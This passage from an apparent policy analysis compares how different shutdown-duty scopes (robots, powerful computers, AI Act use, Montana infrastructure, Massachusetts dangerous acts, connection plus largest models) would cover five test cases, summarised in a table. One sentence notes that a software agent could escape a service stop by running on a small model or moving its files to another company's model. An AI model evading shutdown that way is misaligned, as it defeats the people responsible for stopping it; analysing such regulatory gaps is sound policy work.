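In the table, "covered" means a shutdown duty with that scope would apply to the case as it stands. "Partly" means it would apply only in some circumstances or to part of the system. The Montana column uses the deleted shutdown clause because the enacted law would leave every row empty. The Massachusetts column assumes that legislators added a shutdown duty for robots used in the acts the bill bans.

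In the connection column, the warehouse fleet is marked as covered because each machine would have its own cut-off, even if the planning software in the distant data centre kept running. The software agent is only partly covered because it may use a model too small for the service stop to apply, or move its files to another company's model. The home computer itself is missed, although any dangerous equipment connected to it would still need a cut-off.

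| Test case | Robots only | All powerful computers | Use (AI Act) | Infrastructure (Montana, as introduced) | Dangerous acts (Massachusetts) | Connection, plus the largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Covered | Partly | Partly | Missed | Partly | Covered |
| Warehouse fleet | Partly | Partly | Partly | Missed | Partly | Covered |
| Grid software | Missed | Partly | Partly | Covered | Missed | Covered |
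| Software agent | Missed | Covered | Partly | Missed | Missed | Partly |
| Home computer | Missed | Partly | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
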